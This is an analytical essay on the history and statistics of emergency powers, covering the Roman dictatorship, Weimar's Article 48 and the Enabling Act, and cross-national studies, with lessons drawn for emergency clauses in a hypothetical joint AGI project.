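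Some Roman dictators changed the constitution, although Machiavelli claimed they were not allowed to. According to van den Berge, the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar lists seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. They may still have needed an assembly to vote for those laws. If so, dictators were free to propose large changes, and the protection was the assembly's vote.

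### Why most dictators gave up power

Historians offer several explanations for the dictators' good behaviour, and none is easy to test.

A narrow task made abuse easy to see. Manlius's task was to hammer in a nail, and everyone in Rome could see that he didn't need an army for that. But mandates could also grow. The review of *Dictator* describes dictators who took on a second military task, or who stayed to hold elections after fighting a war. Wilson considers this consistent with the rule because others asked them to take on the new task.

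Requiring someone else to nominate the dictator kept ambitious consuls from promoting themselves. This rule explains who became dictator better than why he resigned. It also protected poorly against factions, because a patrician consul could name a patrician dictator to run an election in the patricians' favor.

Devereaux puts more weight on the dictator's lack of a loyal army. Roman soldiers in this period were citizens doing temporary service, so a dictator who wanted to abolish the voting assemblies would have had to rely on the men who voted in them. He also had too little time to win their personal loyalty. Wilson likewise says that dictators before the first century BC could not count on a loyal army, but his reviewer says this "might be discussed", without explaining why. The explanation fits later history, since Sulla and Caesar had each led the same soldiers for years before using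 them against Rome. But the customs of the old dictatorship had also lapsed by then, and it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

If the army was the main safeguard, the members of a joint AGI project have more reason to worry than the Romans did. A general needed years of campaigning to win an army's loyalty, but a member with sole control of the project might need only a single emergency to train its AI systems to obey that member.

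De Wilde thinks custom mattered most, in particular *fides*, roughly good faith or trustworthiness. Van den Berge explains that *fides* was a legal idea, a moral idea and a goddess with a temple on the Capitol. In one of Livy's stories, a schoolmaster from the besieged town of Falerii offers his pupils to the Romans as hostages. The Roman general Camillus has the boys whip the schoolmaster back to town, and the townspeople are so impressed that they surrender. A magistrate raised on such stories might well have been ashamed to cling to power.

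But Livy, who lived from 59 BC to AD 17, wrote partly to give readers examples of good and bad conduct, so he would probably have shown custom restraining dictators whether or not it actually did. His history also rests on thin evidence. Even the wars of 343 to 290 BC took place nearly a century before Romans began to write narrative history, according to *The Early Roman Dictatorship*, a conference abstract.

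The historian Timothy Cornell, whom Key to Umbria quotes, considers many of the dictatorships before 367 BC extremely uncertain. Wilson lists 20 from that period, nearly a quarter of his total. They include both of Cincinnatus's dictatorships and Manius Valerius's, which provide some of the best stories of dictators giving up power. Cornell thinks only the first of Camillus's five dictatorships has a serious claim to be historical, which casts doubt on the clash with the tribunes in 368 BC.

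Cornell trusts the record more after 366 BC, and about 40 dictatorships fall between 363 and 300 BC. But he thinks that after 356 BC even the military dictators were more or less routine stand-ins for the consuls. Of the 12 dictators between 300 and 220 BC, only one is recorded as commanding an army. Others held elections or hammered in ritual nails, which gave them little opportunity to seize the state. The later record shows Romans repeatedly granting a superior power and getting it back over about 160 years, but it contains far fewer than 66 serious tests of whether a dictator would give up an army.

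### Why the office lapsed, and what replaced it

The Romans appointed their last dictator of the old kind in 202 BC, near the end of the war with Hannibal, and didn't appoint another dictator for 120 years. Rome's wars had moved to Spain, Greece, Africa and Syria, so a defeat no longer put the city in immediate danger. The Senate could also let commanders keep a consul's powers after their year in office. This gave Rome several generals at once and made it easier to keep a consul at home to hold elections. Wilson adds that senators preferred to manage crises together and were reluctant to trust one man.

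Van den Berge compares these commanders to dictators, because nobody in their own provinces could veto them. Unlike dictators, they did not have to resign once they had dealt with an emergency, and some stayed for years. Gaius Marius held continuous command from 107 to 100 BC. Rome had in effect moved a crisis power into ordinary government, where the customs that had restrained it no longer applied.

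The Senate eventually devised a different method for emergencies at home. In 133 BC many senators wanted the consul to use force against Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who was pushing through land reform. The consul refused, and since normally only a consul could name a dictator, the senators could not get one appointed either. A group of senators and their followers killed Gracchus anyway. The senators had faced the choice between inaction and illegality that worried Machiavelli, partly because the power to name a dictator belonged to a separate official.

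In 121 BC the Senate urged the consul Opimius to protect the state against Tiberius's brother Gaius, and Opimius's men killed Gaius and many of his supporters. Historians call this kind of decree the *senatus consultum ultimum*, the Senate's final decree. It created no new office, set no end date, and left the consuls to judge what the danger required. It also left the law unchanged, so a consul who killed citizens without trial could later be prosecuted and have to persuade a court that the danger had justified it. Opimius was acquitted, but Cicero, who had five conspirators executed without trial in 63 BC, went into exile five years later.

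The decree resembles Oren Gross's proposal that officials break the law openly and seek approval afterwards. The threat of prosecution gave consuls some reason for restraint, but the outcome depended heavily on who was in power when the case came up. The Senate also judged emergencies in which it was a party. In January 49 BC it passed the decree against Caesar after two tribunes had tried to veto action against him. They fled to his camp, and he used their treatment to justify marching on Rome.

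### Sulla and Caesar

By then Sulla had revived the title of dictator. He captured Rome in 82 BC, when one consul was dead and the other had fled. Normally an *interrex*, a temporary official, would have held elections for new consuls. Sulla had the Senate choose one, then made him propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. Sulla's troops were killing his opponents by the thousand, so the assembly had little choice but to pass it. The law gave him a mandate to reform the constitution, which no dictator had held before, and let him alone judge when he had finished. Schmitt would have called this a sovereign dictatorship.

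| | Dictators before 201 BC | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul named them, usually on the Senate's advice | A special law, passed under threat from his army | A special law in 49 BC, then further appointments |
| Duration | Until they finished the task | No limit, but he resigned by 79 BC | Four appointments by 44 BC, the last of them "perpetual" |
| Law-making | They needed an assembly's vote | He could legislate by decree | He could legislate by decree |
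| Tribunes | They could probably obstruct a dictator at home | They could not block his acts | He threatened them with violence |
| Armed backing | Citizen soldiers under a short command | Soldiers he had led for more than five years | Soldiers he had led in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC |

Sulla and Caesar each marched on Rome before becoming dictator, which supports Machiavelli's view that force came first and the title followed. The title still mattered, since both men went to some trouble to get it. Rome had not appointed a dictator for 120 years before Sulla, so nobody alive had seen one finish a task and resign, which made the office easier to take over. A fast-track clause that a project never used or rehearsed might likewise become easy to reinterpret.

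In Wilson's account, Sulla saw himself as restoring the old republic and resigned once he thought he had done so, whereas Caesar used the dictatorship to rule an empire. Wilson also notes that Sulla carried out his proscriptions (published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill) as a general, before he became dictator. Caesar's "perpetual" title may have meant only that he would stay dictator without interruption for as long as he saw fit, but he alone would still have decided when the emergency ended.

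Sulla's former lieutenants soon began to undo the reforms he had made as dictator, and Devereaux argues that Caesar's perpetual dictatorship spurred on the men who murdered him in March 44 BC. Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the office and making it a capital crime to accept it. In 22 BC the Romans offered the dictatorship to Augustus, Caesar's heir, who turned it down because he had already found other ways to rule alone.

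## Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution

The Romans left their emergency power to custom, but the founders of the Weimar Republic wrote theirs into Article 48 of the 1919 constitution. It let the president act without parliament's prior approval, and let parliament cancel his measures afterward. In 1933 Hitler's government used it to suspend civil liberties, and it has been the standard example of a dangerous emergency clause ever since. But Article 48 had more safeguards than its reputation suggests, and they failed mainly because of a different article of the constitution.

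### The text and its safeguards

Under *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (1919), if public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take whatever measures he needed to restore them, including using the army. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.

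The chancellor (the head of government) or another minister had to countersign every presidential order. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected lower house, without delay, and had to lift any measure if a simple majority there demanded it. Article 48 also called for a national law to settle the details.

The Reichstag never passed that law, and the omission was known at the time. Archivportal-D's *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung* describes a government file that contains a 1924 article called "The missing law on Article 48" and a 1926 letter from President Hindenburg to Chancellor Marx. Without the law, the president alone judged whether an emergency existed and what it required, so the same person declared the emergency and held the emergency powers.

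The countersignature was a weak check because the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. A chancellor also had to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence, which might have kept the president from choosing someone who would sign anything. But Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within 30 days after that, so there could be no Reichstag to annul a decree for up to 90 days. A standing committee guarded parliament's rights in the meantime, but it had only the powers of a committee of inquiry.

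The drafters chose this arrangement deliberately, because they feared an all-powerful parliament and wanted an elected president who could balance it. Dissolution was meant to let the voters settle disputes between the two.

### Ebert's decrees and Hindenburg's

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, used Article 48 136 times between 1919 and 1925, first against uprisings from the left and right and then against hyperinflation. Parliament's annulment power worked at least once. In May 1920 parliament demanded an end to the state of siege, and the government lifted it everywhere except the Ruhr, in time for an election the following month. Ebert also stretched the mandate by letting his chancellor use the article to deal with the currency, though it was doubtful whether a clause about public safety covered this.

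Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal who succeeded Ebert in 1925, issued 109 decrees from 1930 to 1932, fewer than Ebert had issued but in half the time.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

The legal scholar Hans Schneider counts 42 decrees for 1931 (Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*), which hardly changes the shift shown in the table. If anything, the table understates that shift, because one decree could cover as much as many statutes. A decree of December 1930 contained 26 laws and a three-year economic programme, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Evening Post's *Hindenburg Acts* (1930).

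Ebert issued decrees with the agreement of the government and parliament, whereas Hindenburg's chancellors used decrees because they could not get parliament's agreement. How often a project invoked its fast-track clause would therefore be a poor measure of danger, unless someone also recorded whether the members it bypassed would have consented.

### July 1930

In March 1930 a coalition that ran from the Social Democrats to the business-friendly German People's Party broke up over unemployment benefits. Hindenburg asked Heinrich Brüning, of the Catholic Centre Party, to form a government without the Social Democrats, who were the largest party. He promised Brüning emergency decrees before Brüning faced the Reichstag. Brüning survived his first confidence vote. Time magazine reported that he came to it carrying a red leather case that everyone knew held a signed order dissolving the chamber.

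On 16 July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Brüning's bill to raise taxes and cover the deficit, by 256 votes to 193. *July 1930*, part of Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology of the republic, records that President Hindenburg then put a modified version into force by decree. No president had done this before with a bill the Reichstag had just voted down, and whether the constitution allowed it is disputed.

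On 18 July the Social Democrats moved to annul the decree, and the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 in favour. Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator* describes Brüning taking a paper dissolving the Reichstag from his red case and reading it to the end while deputies tried to shout him down. Eight days after the vote, on Saturday 26 July, Hindenburg signed a new emergency decree, according to a newspaper report headed *Die Notverordnung*.

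Article 25, which let the president dissolve the Reichstag, weakened its power under Article 48 to annul his emergency decrees. He could respond to an annulment by dissolving the Reichstag, which cost the deputies their seats and forced them to fight an election. He stayed in office and could reissue the decree during the campaign. The ban on dissolving twice for the same reason gave little protection, since the next dispute would concern a different decree, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag twice more in 1932. The deputies could try to remove the president, but that took a two-thirds vote and then a referendum. If the voters kept him, he began a new term and the deputies faced another election.

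Rossiter wanted tighter wording, which might have made the July decree harder to defend but would not have kept the Reichstag in session to object to it. Schmitt expected written limits to fail in extreme emergencies, but the Reichstag's power to object failed in a dispute over a budget.

A fast-track clause could have the same flaw, even though nobody can dissolve a group of governments. If the clause let whoever held the emergency powers find members in breach of the treaty, and members in breach lost their votes, the holder could disqualify the members who were about to end the emergency.

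### Why the Social Democrats stopped objecting

In the September election the Nazis won 18% of the vote and became the second-largest party. Annulling a decree now meant risking another election in which the Nazis might do even better.

Hindenburg signed a package of decrees on 1 December, mostly spending cuts, and five days later the Social Democrats voted against repealing them. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* attributes their vote to the risk of another dissolution and to some benefits the party had negotiated for workers, such as exempting the unemployed from health insurance contributions. The Evening Post reported at the time that Brüning was relying on the other parties' fear of the "Hitlerites".

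The Social Democrats continued to tolerate Brüning's government and opposed motions of no confidence in it. Each decision was defensible, but together they left the Reichstag's power to annul decrees unused while decrees came to outnumber statutes. The members of an AGI project might likewise tolerate a great deal if they thought that annulling an emergency measure would make the leading member leave in the middle of a race.

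### Prussia and the Reichstag fire

Hindenburg dropped Brüning at the end of May 1932 and appointed Franz von Papen, who had hardly any support in the Reichstag. On 20 July Papen's government used Article 48 to take over Prussia, by far the largest German state, whose Social Democratic government had lost its majority in a state election. In September the Reichstag voted against Papen by more than 500 votes to 32. Papen had put a dissolution order on the speaker's desk during the vote, and Hindenburg upheld the dissolution.

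When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the national government already controlled Prussia and its police. An earlier government that did not share Hitler's aims had used emergency powers to remove the kind of rival institution that Machiavelli thought kept Roman dictators harmless.

On 27 February a fire badly damaged the Reichstag building, and the Nazis called it the start of a Communist revolution. Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day. The decree, translated in the online collection German History in Documents and Images as *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*, suspended all seven rights "until further notice", although Article 48 allowed only temporary suspension. It also let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order.

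No Reichstag was sitting to annul the decree, because Hitler had called an election for 5 March. Police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats during the campaign. The Nazis still won only 43.9% of the vote and needed their nationalist partners for a majority. The decree stayed in force throughout the dictatorship, and the government based thousands of later orders on it.

### An enabling act with an expiry date

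Hitler also wanted his cabinet to make laws without the Reichstag or the president. He had a respectable precedent, since German parliaments had often given governments lawmaking power for a limited time. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists twelve such "enabling acts" from 1914 to 1933.

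The Reichstag passed two enabling acts in late 1923, when hyperinflation and the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr required quick action. The October act, passed with 24 votes against, authorised the government to take the financial, economic and social measures it considered urgently necessary. In December the Reichstag passed a similar act for the next government, with 8 votes against. Both acts lapsed within months and the Reichstag went back to legislating, but some of that winter's emergency measures were permanent. A decree issued less than four weeks after the December act abolished trial by jury to save money, and the mixed panels of judges and lay people that replaced juries still sit today.

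Schneider found that officials drafting Hitler's act began by copying the December 1923 text almost word for word. By 20 March the draft went much further, allowing the cabinet to pass full laws, including ones that departed from the constitution, and to adopt budgets, borrow money and conclude treaties without the Reichstag. In return the act protected the existence of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the upper house, which represented the states) and the powers of the president. It would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's.

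An act of this kind needed two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree. Hitler's coalition had 340 seats. According to the cabinet minutes that Schneider quotes, Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick calculated how the threshold would fall if the Communists' seats did not count, and proposed banning their party and perhaps putting its supporters in labour camps. Hermann Göring suggested ordering some Social Democrats out of the chamber.

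On 23 March 444 members voted for the act and 94 Social Democrats voted against it. The 81 Communists and the other 26 Social Democrats were in custody or in hiding. The 444 votes, including 73 from the Centre Party, were more than two-thirds of the full membership of 647, so Hitler would have won even if everyone had attended. Because of the absences, he could also have won with the Centre voting against him, since the other 371 votes were more than two-thirds of the 538 cast. If the Centre's Bavarian sister party had voted against him too, he would have been seven votes short, unless Göring had then removed more members. Hitler could not have passed the act without the Centre if the rule had required two-thirds of all members, present or not.

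The Centre might then have bargained harder. It asked for a small committee that the government would keep informed. Brüning later recalled that it also asked for a letter promising to restore the liberties suspended in February, and that Hitler and Frick twice assured the Centre's leader that the letter was on its way. The letter never came, and the Centre gave up its votes without a written commitment. Schneider doubts Brüning's account of the timing, since the second and third readings together took about four minutes, but he thinks talks took place, probably in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech.

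The act's protections did not last. In 1934 the government abolished the Reichsrat, and Hitler took over the presidency when Hindenburg died. By then the Nazis were the only legal party. An all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943, according to *Extension of the “Enabling Act”* from German History in Documents and Images. The Allies repealed it in September 1945, according to a Deutscher Bundestag fact sheet.

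The research service's paper quotes the view that the Enabling Act of 1933 was given an expiry date to make it look like its predecessors. The Enabling Act had an expiry date and the Reichstag Fire Decree did not, yet both lasted until Germany's defeat. The enabling acts of 1923 did expire, when the Reichstag could still refuse to renew them. A sunset clause in a joint AGI project would likewise work only if the holder of the emergency powers could not choose, threaten or exclude the members who vote on renewal.

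### Whether Article 48 destroyed parliament or replaced a missing majority

On one reading, Hindenburg's circle used the decree power to destroy parliamentary government. *The Brüning Cabinet (March 30, 1930)*, from German History in Documents and Images, takes the speed of Brüning's appointment as a sign that opponents of parliament had been working towards it for some time. Brüning said from the start that he would govern by decree if the Reichstag did not support him. The July votes also suggest that he gave up on parliament early. His side gained 28 votes in the two days between them, and the decree would have survived if eight more deputies had changed sides. A chancellor who could not use decrees would have had a strong reason to seek those eight votes.

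The historian Helga Timm argues in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930* (1952) that the coalition that fell in March 1930 was the only one the distribution of seats allowed, and that nobody managed to form a democratic majority after it. On this view, the government turned to Article 48 because Germany needed a budget in the middle of a depression and the parties could not agree on one.

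Timm's reading is much stronger for 1932 than for 1930. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, and they could bring down any government but would never have formed one together. An unbreakable annulment power would have helped them more than it would have helped democracy. But the decree power had contributed to that deadlock. The Nazis made their breakthrough in the 1930 election, which Brüning brought about to save a decree, although the Reichstag's term could have run until 1932. They might have done just as well later, since unemployment kept rising.

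The acts of 1923 are also evidence that decrees were avoidable, because in an equally severe crisis the Reichstag granted wide powers by huge majorities at the government's request. The comparison is imperfect, since the extreme parties were far weaker then. Probably the lack of a majority created the demand for decrees, and Article 48 then removed much of the pressure to build a new one. Parties could leave unpopular cuts to the president and avoid the blame.

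A joint AGI project could drift the same way if its members had a lasting disagreement, such as over how much safety testing to require before each new model. The leading member could call each delay an emergency, and after doing so a few times it would have little reason to negotiate.

### Repairs in Germany and France

West Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, took away nearly all of the president's independent power. It also requires the Bundestag, the Reichstag's successor, to elect a new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one, so parties that agree on nothing else can no longer combine to bring down a government. This addresses the lack of a parliamentary majority as well as the president's decree power, because a chancellor who loses a vote on a bill can stay in office and negotiate. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Articles 79 and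 80 rule out Weimar-style enabling acts. In 1968, West Germany added rules for wartime emergencies, which prohibit dissolving the Bundestag while they apply.

France's 1958 constitution also lets the president rule by decree in a grave crisis. Article 16 requires him to consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, and to aim his measures at getting the normal institutions working again. He cannot dissolve the National Assembly while he holds the powers, which rules out the method Brüning used.

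However, the president still decides alone when the emergency begins, and the article sets no date for its end. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961, when generals in French Algeria revolted. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. Since 2008, sixty members of either house have been able to ask the Constitutional Council after thirty days whether the conditions for using the powers still hold.

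## What cross-country data show about states of emergency

Dramatic cases are a poor guide to what usually happens in states of emergency, though writers on emergency powers return to Rome and Weimar partly for their drama. States of emergency are common. About nine in ten constitutions provide for them, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, according to *This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021). The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have done much of the statistical work on emergency clauses, and other researchers compare countries to find out whether emergencies damage democracy and whether the wording of a clause makes any difference. Crises and constitutions are not randomly assigned, so most of the results are correlations with more than one plausible explanation.

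### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency (*When Democracy has a Fever*, 2019). Their data covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They describe their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They measured decline using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, collected by the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Sweden, which show 54 cases of a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down. They matched these ratings with two sources on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

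In a later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, the figure is 75%. The number of democracies and the years are the same, so the increase probably comes from a change in the coding or the statistical model. A figure that changes this much between drafts is only a rough estimate. Lührmann and Rooney also became more confident in their interpretation. In 2019 they compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. They later dropped the comparison and wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that emergencies circumvent democratic processes.

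The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy's ordinary risk of starting to decline were 2% a year, the risk in a year with an emergency would be 3.5%, and the great majority of emergencies would still pass without a decline. Lührmann and Rooney add that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That is close to the usual rate, since about four in five democracies break down once a serious decline has begun, with or without an emergency.

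The larger problem is that a failing democracy may cause both the emergency and the decline. A coup attempt or an insurgency can weaken a democracy and also give its government a good reason to declare an emergency. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency because it is convenient, and might have succeeded without it. Adjusting for income and inequality does not account for a leader's intentions. These possibilities have very different implications for someone drafting a fast-track clause, since an emergency clause is to blame only if the decline would have been less likely, or slower, without it.

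Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the effects of an emergency from a democratic decline that had already begun. President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and his government then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. But it had been tightening its control of the courts and the media for years before the coup, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of five countries. The other countries are South Korea, India, Hungary and Venezuela, and the institute concludes that emergencies sped up a decline in all of them. It chose countries that had declined, so the comparison can't show how often emergencies lead to decline, and the institute says that the outcome is not inevitable. In South Korea, President Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024 collapsed within a night because crowds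 turned out, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. An AGI project whose security depended mostly on AI systems would have fewer people who could hesitate to carry out such an order.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compares emergencies by cause in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies after domestic events that people had caused were associated with democratic decline, but emergencies after natural disasters were not. If the legal powers caused the decline on their own, it should be nearly as likely after a flood as after a riot. The result therefore suggests that much of the link found by Lührmann and Rooney comes from political conflict. It isn't conclusive, because governments may also take narrower powers after a flood and give them up sooner. Peltz also found less abuse where a country had an independent high court, opposition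 parties able to investigate the government, and certain designs of emergency clause, which suggests that institutions matter too.

Most of the crises a joint AGI project would face are man-made. A stolen model or a rival's breakthrough involves an opponent, and members would often disagree about how serious the crisis is.

Emergency powers could also cause crises. In his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney argues that leaders who stand to gain emergency powers have a reason to invite crises that let them claim those powers. This hypothesis applies Justice Jackson's worry about kindling emergencies to war and unrest.

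### An index of emergency powers and a study of disasters

Lührmann and Rooney's result concerns emergencies in general, but drafters need to know which clauses are dangerous. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2016) presents an index built for this purpose. It has six parts, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most favourable to the executive. Three parts measure how easily the executive can declare an emergency, and their average is the "cost" index, on which a high score means a low cost. The other three measure what the executive gains by declaring one, and their average is the "benefit" index.

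The index is usefully explicit, but it gives all six parts equal weight and records only constitutional text. A coder who read only Article 48 of the Weimar constitution would miss the president's power to dissolve parliament, which came from Article 25 and did more harm than most of the powers in Article 48.

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt used the index to test whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. They chose disasters because governments don't cause events such as earthquakes in order to gain power. Their data cover 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. Each observation is a country in a year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people. They estimated deaths from the number of people affected, the two indices, and many other characteristics, including income, population, region and type of government.

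Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries granting more emergency powers had more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected if the powers worked as intended. The coefficient on the benefit index is 0.807. Because the model uses the logarithm of deaths, a country with the highest possible score would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as a similar country with the lowest, though the margin of error is wide, from about 1.3 to 4 times. Few pairs of countries differ that much in their scores, and granting one more of the three powers in full corresponds to about 31% more deaths. The cost index had no clear association with deaths.

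They also tested each of the six parts separately. The percentages below convert their coefficients for the full sample.

| Part of the index | What a score of 1 means | Deaths at 1 compared with 0 | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The executive can do so easily | 3% lower | No |
| Who must approve | The executive needs no one else's approval | 26% lower | No |
| Permitted grounds | The constitution lists many | 50% higher | Yes |
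| Dissolving parliament | The executive may do so | 25% higher | No |
| Suspending rights | The executive may suspend many | 68% higher | Yes |
| Seizing property and censoring the media | The executive may do both | 25% higher | No |

The approval row is the most relevant to vetoes. Countries that let the executive act without anyone's approval had somewhat fewer deaths, as Machiavelli would have expected. This result could easily be due to chance, although the evidence is a little stronger outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The data therefore weakly support the case for speed but don't support the case for broad powers.

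### Whether broad powers caused the deaths

Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that their estimates are evidence of cause and effect, because disasters strike more or less at random and countries with more disasters do not have systematically different clauses. But this is not enough to establish causation, because countries do not choose their constitutions at random. Those that wrote broad emergency powers may differ from those that did not in other ways that affect how many people die.

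Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier paper, *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (2015), examines which political and economic factors lead countries to put emergency provisions in their constitutions. Some of those factors could plausibly affect death tolls too. For example, a country with a history of coups might give its executive broad powers, and might also have worse hospitals and a less reliable civil service than its income would suggest. A country whose ordinary rules give many bodies a veto might want broad emergency powers to compensate, and the same vetoes might slow its preparations for disasters. The members of a joint AGI project would similarly want a fast-track clause because the ordinary rules gave so many of them a veto.

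Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between years with a declared emergency, which made up 23% of the observations, and years without one. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a causal reading. If broad powers caused deaths because officials used them badly, the extra deaths should be concentrated in the emergency years.

They suggest that a clause can influence what a government does in a crisis even without a formal declaration. This is possible, since officials who expect to get away with censorship may censor without declaring an emergency. Their estimates for declared emergencies are also imprecise, so they could have missed a real difference. But a simpler explanation is that countries with broad emergency powers tend to share some other trait, such as a political system in which nobody can hold the executive to account, and that this trait causes deaths whether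 or not anyone invokes the clause. If so, rewriting the clause would not save lives.

A study of countries that changed their clauses would help decide between these explanations, but constitutions rarely change. The model in *Emergencies* accounts for 79% of the variation in deaths between countries but only 4% of the variation within a country over time, so almost all its evidence about clauses comes from comparing countries.

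Bjørnskov and Voigt also conclude that governments with easier access to emergency powers, or more of them, violate human rights more in serious disasters. Their published table does not support this well, because none of the coefficients on the emergency clauses is statistically significant for either of its two measures of human rights. One measure covers freedoms such as speech and movement, and the other covers protection from abuses such as torture. The results are firmer for armed conflict, which was more common where the executive gained more power.

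### What leads governments to declare an emergency

In the spring of 2020, nearly every government faced the same virus at nearly the same time, so their decisions are easier to compare than responses to different earthquakes. By 10 May, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This time is different* concludes that the main determinant of whether a government declared one was the power it stood to gain, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

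"Irrelevant" may be too strong, because many governments declared emergencies in March, before they knew how badly the virus would hit them, and a government acting on forecasts would not have waited for people to die. It is harder to find another explanation for the finding about power, which supports Rossiter's rule that those who will hold emergency power should not decide when it begins.

Some governments got the powers they wanted without declaring a state of emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments with wide decree powers were less likely to declare an emergency, which suggests that they used decrees as a substitute. The same could happen under Intelsat for AGI, where the US can make every ordinary decision alone. If the fast-track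 clause came with demanding conditions, the US could avoid using it by describing a crisis measure as an ordinary decision.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier work bears on the disagreement between Machiavelli, who feared what happens without an emergency clause, and Jackson, who feared that a clause would encourage emergencies. Countries without an emergency clause in their constitution were more likely to declare an emergency than countries with one, and they usually did so under an ordinary statute. Among countries with a clause, those that made it easier to declare an emergency did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. An easy clause may therefore encourage emergencies, as Jackson feared, but omitting the clause does not seem to prevent them.

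They also found that countries under a state of emergency after a terrorist attack later suffered more attacks. The same doubt about cause applies here, because a government that expects more attacks has more reason to declare an emergency.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in the introduction to their book *State of Emergency* that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency adds more to the executive's power. This is relevant to the ratchet hypothesis, although a slow return is not a permanent change. The finding fits the idea that people are slower to give up a power when it is more valuable. The severity of the crisis could also explain it, since severe crises may lead governments both to take more power and to need it for longer.

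### Unlawful emergencies and the second chamber

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) tests whether governments obey their constitutions, which the studies so far take for granted. It examines 853 declarations and classifies 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or extended it beyond the constitutional time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies after political turmoil were more often unlawful than those after natural disasters.

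Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament also had to approve the declaration. This seems to count against adding safeguards. It would be discouraging for a joint AGI project, because the obvious way to make a fast-track clause safer is to require more members to agree before anyone can use it.

The evidence for this result is thin. According to a longer summary of the same study, it comes from 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events. At the overall rate of 13%, only about 13 of these would have been unlawful. The true number is probably higher, since turmoil produces more violations, but coding a few cases differently might still change the result. Bjørnskov and colleagues also describe the finding in two ways. In one description, violations are associated with requiring the second chamber's approval, and in the other with having two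 chambers. These are different claims, because many countries have a second chamber with no role in emergencies. A summary of the version in their 2024 book, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, repeats the findings about autocracies and turmoil but leaves this one out.

Even if the correlation is real, it could arise without any government behaving worse, because each additional approval requirement is another rule to break. If governments neglected each required approval 5% of the time, whatever the other rules were, 5% of emergencies would be unlawful where one chamber must approve them, and nearly 10% where two must.

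A change in which emergencies governments declare could have the same effect. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 emergencies, 10 of them unlawful. If the need for a second approval prevented 40 of the lawful ones, 10 of the remaining 60 would be unlawful. The rate would rise from 10% to 17% even though the number of violations had not changed. The requirement would still be a success, at least if the 40 emergencies were unnecessary.

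Evasion is the explanation that should worry drafters. A government that could get one chamber's approval but not the other's might ignore both. Governments can evade even a single chamber, as Serbia's did in March 2020. It banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to give the confirmation the constitution required. The approval rule failed because the government controlled whether parliament could meet, much as Hindenburg had by dissolving the Reichstag.

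These explanations make different predictions. If extra rules simply create extra violations, the additional unlawful emergencies should lack only the second chamber's approval. If governments are evading the rules, they should skip the first chamber too, or switch to decrees. Counting which rules each government broke could distinguish the two explanations, if the count also included crises in which the government never declared an emergency.

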